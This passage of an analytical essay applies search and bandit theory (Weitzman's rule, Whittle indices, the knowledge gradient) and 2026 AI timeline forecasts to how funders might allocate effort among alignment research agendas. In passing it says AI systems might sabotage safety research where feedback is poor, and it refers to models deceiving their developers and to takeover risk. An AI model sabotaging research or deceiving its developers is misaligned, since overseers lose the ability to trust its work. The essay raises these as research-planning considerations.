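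Weitzman's order can then do extremely badly, as an example in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* shows. Suppose each of two boxes has a 1% chance of containing 100. Otherwise the first contains 1 and the second contains nothing. The first costs 0.99 to open and is available only in the first round. The second costs 0.9899 and is available in either round. Their reservation prices are 1 and 1.01. These prices don't account for deadlines, so Weitzman's rule opens the second box first and loses the chance to open the first. The expected net gain is about 0.01, compared with 1 from opening the first box in time.

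The paper's own rule guarantees half of the best possible value, up from a previous guarantee of about a quarter. Under this rule, the searcher chooses in advance which boxes to open and in what order, then accepts or rejects each one as soon as it is open. In Weitzman's original model, the searcher loses nothing by fixing the order in advance. With deadlines, no plan with a fixed order can guarantee more than about 78% of the best value, even if every box has the same deadline. A funder with limited time may therefore need to reconsider after each result which agenda to pursue next, as well as whether to stop.

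In other cases, rewards shrink gradually instead of disappearing at a deadline. *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) considers a version in which a reward loses value after the searcher finds it, and gives a rule that achieves at least 73% of the best possible value. This rule also uses a search order fixed in advance.

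## Whether short AI timelines favour proven agendas

A funder who uses these calculations for alignment has to estimate how long the research will matter. Forecasts published in 2026 differ on this by more than twenty years.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some independent forecasters expect a more capable system sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

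The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events.

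Part of the gap arises because the milestones differ, since AI could automate AI research long before it could do every other office job. The panel's dates may also be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. However, accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence about accuracy over twenty years.

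The shorter forecasts also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to take a wide range of dates seriously. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

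The table applies three of these forecasts to the breakthrough model of agendas A and B, assuming for each forecast a constant hazard rate that matches its median date.

| Forecast | Median date | Hazard rate per year | Longest time on B without a breakthrough | Chance of giving up on a good B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | 60% | 8 months | 73% |
| Ord | 2038 | 6% | 3.9 years | 14% |
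| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 | 3% | 5.2 years | 8% |

Even on the shortest forecast, the funder should start with B. But it would have to give up on B so soon that being able to try it raises the funder's expected return by only about 5%. The table also assumes that research stops mattering at the milestone, which some alignment researchers dispute.

### The case for work that pays off soon

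*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post from January 2025, urged people in AI safety to rethink their plans because powerful AI seemed closer than before. The case for moving effort to agendas that pay off soon has four main premises:

- Transformative AI may well arrive within a few years.
- Research that is unfinished by then will be of little use.
- Extra effort achieves more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk will be higher.
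- If AI turns out to be further away, researchers can switch to slower work later.

Even if all four are true, they favour quick agendas, which are not necessarily proven ones. In Weitzman's example, a higher discount rate counted against omega because it was slow, not because it was a long shot. An untested way of monitoring AI systems might give a clear answer within months, while a well-established programme for training new researchers takes years to produce results.

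### Where extra effort achieves most

The third premise is the subject of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Forethought, a research group, uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if AI arrives at a particular time. For work to prevent an AI takeover, a funder would weigh each possible date like this:

Priority = probability of that date × reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

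People who argue for focusing on short timelines usually concentrate on the reduction in risk. Forethought adds that avoiding a takeover may be worth more on some timelines than on others. If AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, governments will have little time to prevent a small group from seizing power. If it takes until 2045, authoritarian governments may have more influence over the result.

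Two Forethought researchers estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities, including the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power. One got 0.21 for automation by 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ widely, but both are higher for 2035, by 29% and 54%. If the two dates are equally likely, effort aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to have the same value. If 2035 is twice as likely, the reduction has to be about 2.6 to 3.1 times as large.

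Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, but that funders should plan for dates closer to 2035. Spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard because new projects need time to find and train staff. Money can also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2 to 6.

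These estimates are too fragile to settle the question. The researchers call several of their inputs guesses and say they could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day. They also did not estimate how much risk any project would remove, although the comparison depends on it.

A funder's estimate of the danger also matters. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. Early arrival then accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points of total risk, so it deserves more attention than its probability suggests. A funder who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI arrives early might instead give more attention to later arrival, because extra effort could make more difference when there is time to succeed.

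### Work that takes several years

Slow projects can keep most of their expected value, contrary to what the other premises imply. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value and needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as an immediate project to compete with it.

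The discount is much larger on shorter timelines. Ord also describes an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which gave a 63% chance that AI at the level of top human experts would arrive by the end of the next US presidential term, in early 2033. A project that finished then would keep 37% of its value, so it would have to be 2.7 times as valuable as an immediate one to match it. Ord notes that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that an option taking five to ten years would remain the best about half the time.

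Researchers cannot always postpone slow work. An eight-year project will be ready by 2035 if it begins in 2027, but not if it begins in 2030. Doctoral training, foundational research and new fields all depend on steps that must happen one after another. Work that responds to the details of current AI systems is easier to postpone, because those details will have changed anyway.

Ord thinks that the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, but that people already working on AI safety may do too little work that takes five years or more. Diminishing returns are also a reason to do both quick and slow work. Suppose n units of quick work produce √n units of value, and n units of slow work produce 2√n if there is time to finish. If there is a 30% chance that AI arrives first, slow work should receive 66% of the effort, and if the chance is 70%, it should still receive 26%.

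### Handing unfinished agendas to AI researchers

Unfinished research might also keep some of its value. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that AI systems could continue research agendas that people have no hope of completing in time. If people had already partly worked out an agenda, they could direct these systems more precisely and rely less on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, which has few immediate uses.

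A small amount of human work could have a high value of information if it redirects much more AI work. Suppose a funder has 10 units of human effort left, after which AI researchers will supply 100 more. If people and AI both work on A, the total value is 110. The funder could instead use its 10 units on the standard pilot of B, which produces only information. If the AI researchers then choose between A and B based on the result, each unit of their work is worth 1.34 on average, for a total of 134. The pilot is worthwhile even though people will never have time to finish B themselves.

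The benefit of a pilot depends on someone acting on the result. In a discussion of Nesov's post, one reader objected that the leaders of AI companies would assign AI researchers only to agendas they respected. In the example, the pilot is worth running only if there is at least a 29% chance that whoever controls the AI researchers will act on its result.

Another reader replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models. Those models may not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have more powerful models than the public does, and far more computing power to run them.

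Other readers questioned the value of the unfinished work. One guessed that short timelines reduce the value of long-horizon research by a factor of ten, and suggested that theorists may like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do. The reader also warned that mistaken theories could mislead AI researchers. A pilot that tests an agenda avoids some of this danger, because people can hand on a negative result too.

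### What AI researchers can already do

AI systems already do a large share of the work at some companies. OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

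Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so these figures do not isolate improvements in the AI, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

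METR estimated from benchmark scores that progress had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the lower figure suggests that a funder should not assume research will continue at its past speed.

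Faster research does not help alignment if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. It scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the length of tasks, the need for new insights and the quality of feedback. A higher score means AI is expected to speed up the work sooner. The weighted averages are 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

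Feedback quality explains almost the entire difference in overall scores between capabilities and safety research. Capabilities areas average 7.5 on this factor and safety areas 3.4. If safety research had equally good feedback, the gap in overall scores would fall from 1.24 to about 0.06. Safety research also needs less computing power, which roughly offsets its disadvantages on the remaining factors.

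The scores combine one person's judgments, made over about a week, with ratings from AI models, so the exact gap means little. A commenter also argued that feedback on capabilities will get worse as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks or months, because developers will need longer tests to find out whether a change has helped, while much safety research can still use short ones.

Within safety research, alignment theory scores lowest (4.04) and tests for dangerous capabilities score highest (5.93). AI may therefore help agendas with visible returns first. That weakens the case for concentrating human effort on them now, because AI could soon do much of that work.

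### Whether AI can judge progress in alignment

Companies still leave most choices between research directions to people. OpenAI reported in September that people set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested some of the judgment that research requires. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks require judgments that nobody can check automatically, though neither measures alignment research directly.

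In the example with 100 units of AI work, the value of human exploration depends heavily on how well AI researchers can run pilots themselves. If they could run the pilot of B as well as people could, people could spend their 10 units on A. The AI researchers would spend 10 units on the pilot and the other 90 on whichever agenda looked better, for a total of 10 + 90 × 1.34 = 130.6. Having people run the pilot instead would add only 3.4. If the AI researchers' pilots were too unreliable to be useful, a human pilot would add 24.

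Poor AI judgment therefore strengthens the case for human exploration now, as long as AI can still do useful work once people have chosen the direction. If AI cannot tell whether its work on B is succeeding, its later effort is worth less too. AI systems might also sabotage safety research, which would be hard to notice where feedback is poor.

### Broad search where answers can be checked

Mathematics shows what AI can do when errors are easier to find. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%) (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). At that rate, an attempt is worth making if success is worth more than about 11 times what the attempt costs, so when attempts are cheap, it can make sense to try almost every problem on the list.

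About 45% of the resulting papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Alignment research rarely has such a test. Suppose an AI system produced 4,000 alignment proposals, of which 372 were sound, and reviewers accepted 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. They would accept about 1,060 proposals, of which about 32% would be sound. Generating more proposals would not raise that percentage, although better reviewing would.

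AI systems can also decide how to divide effort during a project. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps competing research plans in a branching tree. One AI agent proposes and revises plans, and another writes the code and runs the experiments. After each attempt, the system updates the average score of the branch that contains the plan, then chooses where to work next.

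The choice is random, but branches with higher scores have a better chance. The system raises each branch's score to a power, and the chance of choosing a branch is proportional to the result. If r is the fraction of the budget left, the exponent is:

α = min(1/r, 10)

The table shows how this affects a choice between a branch that scores 0.6 and one that scores 0.4.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing the better branch |
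|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% |
| 25% | 4 | 84% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 98% |

The system therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branch as its budget runs down. A funder could respond similarly to shorter timelines. Suppose it planned for ten years and learned after two years that only two more remained. The fraction of its budget left would fall from 80% to 50%, and the chance of choosing the leading agenda would rise from 62% to 69%, so the rule would shift some effort to that agenda without abandoning the other.

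Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which keeps refining a single line of work. On 12 AI research tasks, with the same budget for reading and writing text, PrimeScientist scored an average of 0.774 with 13 attempts per task, while AutoResearch scored 0.702 with 27. Much of the gain comes from one task, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. Most of these results come from a single run per task.

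A separate test on six tasks compared the changing exponent with fixed ones. The changing exponent averaged 0.537 and led on three tasks, while fixed exponents of 0, 3 and 10 averaged 0.502, 0.452 and 0.507. The intermediate exponent, 3, had the lowest average, which suggests that chance had a large influence, since each fixed policy had only two runs per task. Every task had a score to guide the search, so the results show little about agendas whose success is hard to measure.

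### Waiting, exploring now or writing directions down

If AI will soon make research cheaper, a funder might do better to save its money. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives one estimate of the gain. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

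Suppose the same money would buy 1.8 times as much research a year from now. Waiting is then better if the chance that research still matters by then is above 56%. At an annual hazard rate of 60%, the chance is about 55%, so waiting and spending now are almost equal. At 6%, it is 94%, and waiting looks much better. The gain may be smaller than 1.8 times, because METR measured human time on one well-defined engineering task, and AI work also costs money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October.

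Researchers can change the order of their work, although they cannot save their hours as a funder saves money. Suppose an engineering project and a theoretical project would each take a year now, and next year's AI will speed up only the engineering, by a factor of 1.8. Doing the engineering first takes two years in total, while doing the theory first takes about 1.6. Several people in the hand-off and automation debates similarly suggest postponing work that is mainly engineering.

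The exception is engineering needed to choose a direction. If a funder postpones the pilot of B until AI labour is cheap, it may not know then where to use that labour. A small experiment now can therefore be worth more than a larger, cheaper one later.

Writing down a research direction takes less effort than testing it. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends detailed proposals and records of failed experiments, which AI systems could use as training data or background. In the hand-off example, following the pilot's result adds 34 to the total, so spending one more unit on explaining the result clearly would be worthwhile if it made AI researchers about 3 percentage points more likely to follow it.

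A proposal without a pilot is less useful because it leaves B's chance of success at 20%, so AI researchers have no new reason to choose B over A. The proposal would help more if it described a test that could distinguish a good B from a worthless one, because AI researchers could run that test before committing the rest of their effort.

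## Agendas whose results inform each other

Agendas often share an assumption or a tool, so one result can change the prospects of several of them. The calculations so far have treated agendas as independent.

Suppose agendas B and C rest on the same assumption, which has a one in three chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda has a 60% chance of success. If it is false, both fail. As before, a good agenda is worth 4 per unit of effort and a bad one nothing. (This C replaces the one that illustrated the Gittins index.) If B is good, the assumption must be true, so C has a 60% chance. If B is bad, the assumption is probably false, and C's chance is only 10%. Before anyone knows about B, C has the same chance of success as B:

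P(C good) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

The standard pilot of B also changes C's estimated chance of success. A positive result raises B's chance to 64% and C's to about 42%, well above the 25% at which C becomes a better choice than A. A negative result lowers B's chance to 8% and C's to about 14%.

### Why index rules fail

An agenda's index depends only on that agenda, so it cannot reflect what work on B would reveal about C. Suppose agenda D also has a 20% chance of being worth 4, but does not rely on the assumption that B and C share. If a decisive study costs 0.2 per unit of later effort, all three have a reservation price of 3 under Weitzman's rule, so a ranking fixed at the start would not separate them. If the funder studies B and finds it worthless, C's chance of being worth 4 falls to 10% and its reservation price falls to 4 − 0.2/0.1 = 2, while D's is still 3. The funder should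 therefore study D next, and return to C only if D fails too.

In this example, the funder only has to recalculate the reservation prices after each result. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, proved that this is the best policy when options fall into types and each result gives information only about options of the same type. Here B and C are one type and D is another. The proof also requires that, after each result, the reservation price of the remaining options of that type either does not rise or is no higher than the reward just found. B and C meet this condition, because a funder who has found a 4 cannot do better by studying C.

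Recalculation is not enough when a result from one type changes what the searcher should expect from another. In Adam's counterexample, a searcher who already has 0.5 can open a red box or a green one, at a cost of 0.1 each. The red box contains 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal chance, and its reservation price is 0.70. The green box contains 0, 0.6 or 0.95 with equal chance, and its reservation price is 0.65. A poor result from the red box makes the green one so unpromising that the searcher stops. Opening the red box first therefore yields 0.667 on average before costs, while opening only the green one yields 0.683 for the same cost. Choosing the red box for its higher reservation price relies on the searcher still having a good second chance after a poor result, but these two boxes tend to give poor results together.

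*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that when boxes are correlated, the searcher has to balance finding a good box quickly against learning about the boxes still closed. In *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) give the example of a company choosing a design and a training method for its next language model. If one combination does badly in a small test, others that share its design or method will probably do badly too. The company wants to minimize the total time spent on tests and the final training run.

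Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) studied problems of this kind, in which the aim is to minimize total cost, in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*. They showed that the cost of a version of Weitzman's rule is at most 4.43 times that of the best policy that fixes the order of the boxes in advance. Bansal and colleagues reduced the factor to 4, but they also report that no such guarantee is possible when the aim is to maximize the reward minus search costs, which is closer to a research funder's position.

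Index rules can also fail when agendas are independent, as in Doval's example of the schools. *Optimal exploration* (Austen-Smith and Martinelli, 2018) studies another such case, where a decision-maker can run several inconclusive studies before choosing one option and receives nothing until then. A funder running pilots is in a similar position. The paper proves that whether to study the leading option or the runner-up can depend on beliefs about a third option, even if that option won't be studied next. When there is time for two more studies and the top two options are far enough apart, an optimistic decision-maker should study the leader and stop after good news, while a pessimistic one should study the runner-up and stop after bad news.

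### What related and unrelated agendas offer

A study can be more valuable when its result informs decisions about several related agendas. Suppose a funder has two programmes of equal size, both now spent on A, and could move one to B and the other to C. The standard pilot of B is worth 0.34 per unit for the decision about B. After a positive result, C is worth about 1.67 per unit, so the funder should move the other programme too. That adds 0.22 × 0.67 = 0.15, for a total of 0.49. A pilot of D costs the same but informs only the decision about D, so it is worth 0.34.

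The extra 0.15 depends on the funder being able to support both agendas. If it will fund only one, what the pilot reveals about C doesn't affect the choice, because a positive result leaves B ahead of C and a negative result leaves both behind A.

Unrelated agendas give better protection against a shared mistake. The table compares C and D as a second agenda alongside B. The last column assumes that one year of work settles whether an agenda is good, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that the funder can fall back on A.

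| Second agenda | Chance that both are good | Chance that at least one is good | Value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which shares B's assumption | 12% | 28% | 16.7 |
| D, which does not | 4% | 36% | 18.9 |

The expected number of good agendas is 0.4 in both cases. With C, successes tend to occur together, which is less useful to a funder that needs only one. Without a second agenda, the best plan is worth 15.2, so adding D raises that value by more than twice as much as adding C does.

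A funder can use both kinds of agenda. It might pilot B because the result will also help it decide about C, and still keep some effort on D in case the shared assumption is false.

### Beliefs about many agendas

With dozens of agendas, the funder needs a more systematic way to update its beliefs about the others after a study of one. One method is to describe its beliefs about the agendas' values with a joint normal distribution. Each agenda i has a mean, μ_i, and a variance, Σ_ii. Each pair of agendas i and j has a covariance, Σ_ij, which is positive if good news about one is good news about the other. The variances and covariances form the covariance matrix, Σ.

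Suppose a study of agenda x gives an estimate y of its value, with an error variance of v. The mean of every agenda i then changes to:

μ_i′ = μ_i + Σ_ix × (y − μ_x) / (Σ_xx + v)

The term y − μ_x is the surprise in the result. An agenda's mean moves in proportion to its covariance with the agenda studied, so a single result can shift the whole list. The covariances change too:

Σ_ij′ = Σ_ij − Σ_ix × Σ_jx / (Σ_xx + v)

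Agendas B, C and D each have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2.56. The covariance between B and C is 1.28, and D's covariance with either is zero. If a study of B has an error variance of 2.56 and gives an estimate of 3, B's mean rises from 0.8 to 1.9 and C's to 1.35, while D's stays at 0.8.

Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik used these formulas in a 2009 paper to decide what to study next. Their knowledge-gradient rule calculates how much one more study of each agenda would improve the funder's final choice on average:

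KG(x) = E[max_i (μ_i + s_ix Z)] − max_i μ_i, where s_ix = Σ_ix / √(Σ_xx + v)

Z is a standard normal variable that represents the study's unknown result. KG is the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for one study, before subtracting the study's cost. The funder studies the agenda with the highest KG, updates all its beliefs and recalculates KG.

For a funder that will choose a single agenda, a study of B and a study of D both have a KG of 0.36. If B and C rest on opposite assumptions, so that their covariance is −1.28, the KG of a study of B rises to 0.50, because a result that lowers the estimate for B raises the estimate for C, and the funder benefits either way. Iterative alignment and AI control, for example, rest on opposite assumptions about whether models will deceive their developers early on.

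The knowledge gradient looks only one study ahead, so it can undervalue a line of work that needs several studies to change a decision. A normal distribution also poorly describes an agenda worth either 4 or nothing. The greatest practical difficulty is the number of inputs, since the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's review would need 2,415 separate covariances. A funder could instead list about five assumptions, judge how strongly each agenda depends on each one, and calculate the covariances from those 350 judgements, many of which would be zero.

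### Failures that make other projects more promising

When one approach fails, another can become less likely to succeed. But if only one of several approaches can be right, each failure makes the others more likely to be right. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) studies a search in which both effects occur. Its example is the search for how malaria spreads, after Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes it. A researcher who failed to find the parasite in soil might suspect that the available methods could not detect it anywhere. But if the methods did work, the failure made water and mosquitoes more likely sources.

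In their model, an innovation is feasible with probability p. If it is feasible, exactly one project will achieve it, and every project is equally likely to be that one. Suppose p is 50% and there are ten projects, so each starts with a 5% chance of success. After five failures, the chance that the innovation is feasible has fallen to 33%, but each remaining project's chance has risen to 6.7%. After nine failures, both figures are 9.1%. If success is worth 300, the searcher should pay up to 15 for the first project, 20 for the sixth and 27 for the last.

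Benkert and Letina assume a continuous range of projects whose costs rise without limit. They prove that if the search is worth starting, the searcher should continue until a project succeeds. If there were a last round, the searcher would try every project up to the one that just breaks even. If they all failed, each remaining project would become more likely to succeed, so projects costing slightly more would become worth trying. Since the innovation may not be feasible at all, the search could go on forever, though with less and less effort.

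This is the opposite of the advice for an isolated agenda B, which the funder should abandon after long enough without a breakthrough. Benkert and Letina therefore warn against setting an "alarm clock" that ends research at a fixed time, because outsiders may mistake a sensible response to failure for stubbornness. Their result depends on always having another project that costs only slightly more than the last. With a short list of very different agendas, the next one may cost so much more that the funder should stop.

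### How a decent option can narrow a search

Information about one option can affect the search for others even if their values are unrelated. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested this in an online experiment with 180 participants. In each round, a group of five players chose among five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem had a 60% chance of being a low-value topaz, a 20% chance of being a ruby and a 20% chance of being a diamond. The players chose in turn, saw what the group had found, and then chose again. Several players could pick the same mountain, and each received its full value.

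The players started 240 of the 720 rounds with no information. In another 240 they knew where a ruby was, in 120 where a topaz was, and in 120 where a diamond was. Compared with no information, knowing about a ruby reduced the group's earnings by about 5% and the share of unknown mountains it explored by 38.6 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, it also reduced the group's chance of finding one by 56%. Knowing about a topaz had no significant effect, and knowing about a diamond raised earnings.

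The players' incentives explain the result. In some rounds the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11, and an unknown mountain was worth 4 on average. A player who explored one instead of taking a known ruby, worth 6, gave up 2 on average for a 20% chance of gaining 5 in the next period. If all five players take the ruby twice, the group earns 60. If four of them explore the unknown mountains first, the group can expect about 66.8. A single funder directing five teams would choose to explore, but each player gains by leaving the exploration to others. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, the effect on exploration was about half as large, and when only one could, it disappeared.

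Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak early leads. These moderate leads delayed breakthroughs by 2.8 years on average. In 1982, for example, a study linked Tangier disease, a cholesterol disorder, to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates. Scientists did not find the true cause, a different gene, until 1999.

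Promising early finds are not random, so the team also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and tend to receive attention first. This supported the same conclusion. But the database they used rates a gene partly by how many sources link it to the disease, so a neglected gene may look less important than it is.

### Assumptions that alignment agendas share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the ratings are uncertain. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deceptive AI systems. The ratings don't include probabilities, so a funder could use them to decide which covariances are positive but not how large they are.

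Four of the techniques assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and a variant uses ratings from another AI system. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a less capable supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Evidence that people cannot reliably judge answers to very hard questions would count against all four. The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalization also use much the same training process and share almost all their possible failures.

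An even more common assumption is that a model trained to behave well will keep behaving well in new situations. Dung and Mai find that six of the seven techniques depend on this assumption. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

If many agendas share an assumption, testing that assumption may be worth more than testing any one of the agendas. Suppose six agendas depend on the same assumption as B, with the same probabilities, and the funder has a programme of one unit of effort for each. Finding out for certain whether B is good would be worth 2.0, while finding out whether the assumption is true would be worth 2.8. With only two agendas, the figures are 0.88 and 0.93, so the advantage of testing the assumption grows with the number of agendas that rely on it.

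Debate is more like D when paired with representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, only poor generalization from training clearly threatens both methods. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Combining safeguards can greatly reduce risk. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together. A 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would keep the total risk at 1% or more, however many similar safeguards a developer added.

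Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if they fail more often. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, but mostly in the same situations, might only reduce the risk that every safeguard fails from 10% to 8%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the first, would reduce it to 3%.

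## Agendas whose value changes while nobody works on them

The basic bandit model assumes that an agenda does not change while nobody works on it. This is often false in AI research, because a new generation of models can make an established method useless or an abandoned one worth trying again. Jacko (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that the part of the world a decision-maker has not invested in stays the same.

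### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

In 1988 Peter Whittle introduced the restless bandit, a model in which options can change whether or not anyone works on them. Each option is in one of several states. Its payoff and its chance of moving to another state depend on its current state and on whether the funder is working on it. The funder can work on only a fixed number of options at a time.

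Whittle gave each option an index. Take one option by itself, and suppose the funder receives a subsidy, m, for every year it leaves that option idle. The Whittle index is the subsidy at which the funder would be indifferent between working on the option this year and leaving it idle:

r₁(s) + β × E₁[V(s′)] = r₀(s) + m + β × E₀[V(s′)]

Here s is the option's current state, s′ is its state next year, β is the discount factor, r is the year's payoff, and V is the value of the best plan from next year on, including future subsidies. The subscript 1 means working on the option and 0 means leaving it idle. Each year the funder works on the options with the highest indices. If idle options never change, the Whittle index equals the Gittins index.

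The index makes sense only if the option is indexable, which means that raising the subsidy never turns a state in which the funder should rest into one in which it should work. This condition can fail. Suppose a dataset needs a year of maintenance now, after which the funder can leave it alone for three years. Skipping the maintenance saves 2 this year but means spending the next three years rebuilding the dataset. With a subsidy of m per idle year, maintenance yields 3m and skipping it yields 2 + m. The funder should skip the maintenance if m is below 1 and do it if m is above 1, so raising the subsidy can switch the best choice from resting to working.

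Even when every option is indexable, the Whittle rule is generally only an approximation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all such problems. The restless bandit problem is hard because every option may change every year, so the funder cannot plan for one and treat the rest as fixed.

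Whittle made the problem manageable by relaxing one constraint. For example, a funder could work on an average of ten out of 70 agendas each year, instead of exactly ten. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (1990) proves that this relaxation makes almost no difference to the best possible reward per agenda when there are very many agendas. This does not by itself show that the index rule is optimal, but *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2026) reports that index rules often perform well in practice.

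### An agenda that comes and goes

Suppose agenda B is worth 4 in a year when it is applicable to current AI systems and nothing in a year when it is not. If B is applicable one year, it has an 80% chance of being applicable the next, and if it is not, the chance is 10%. Working on B does not change these chances, but the funder can only find out whether B is applicable by spending a year on it.

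If b is the probability that B is applicable this year, the probability next year, without any new evidence, is:

0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b

The table shows what happens to two agendas that the funder leaves alone. One had a 20% chance of being applicable, and the other was known to work. The indices assume a discount factor of 0.9.

| Years left alone | Belief, starting at 20% | Whittle index | Belief, starting at 100% | Whittle index |
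|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.13 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.46 | 80% | 3.20 |
| 2 | 27% | 1.71 | 66% | 3.02 |
| 3 | 29% | 1.88 | 56% | 2.86 |
| Long run | 33% | 2.30 | 33% | 2.30 |

Both beliefs approach 33%, and the gap between them shrinks by 30% a year. Old evidence, whether favorable or unfavorable, therefore loses half its effect in about two years.

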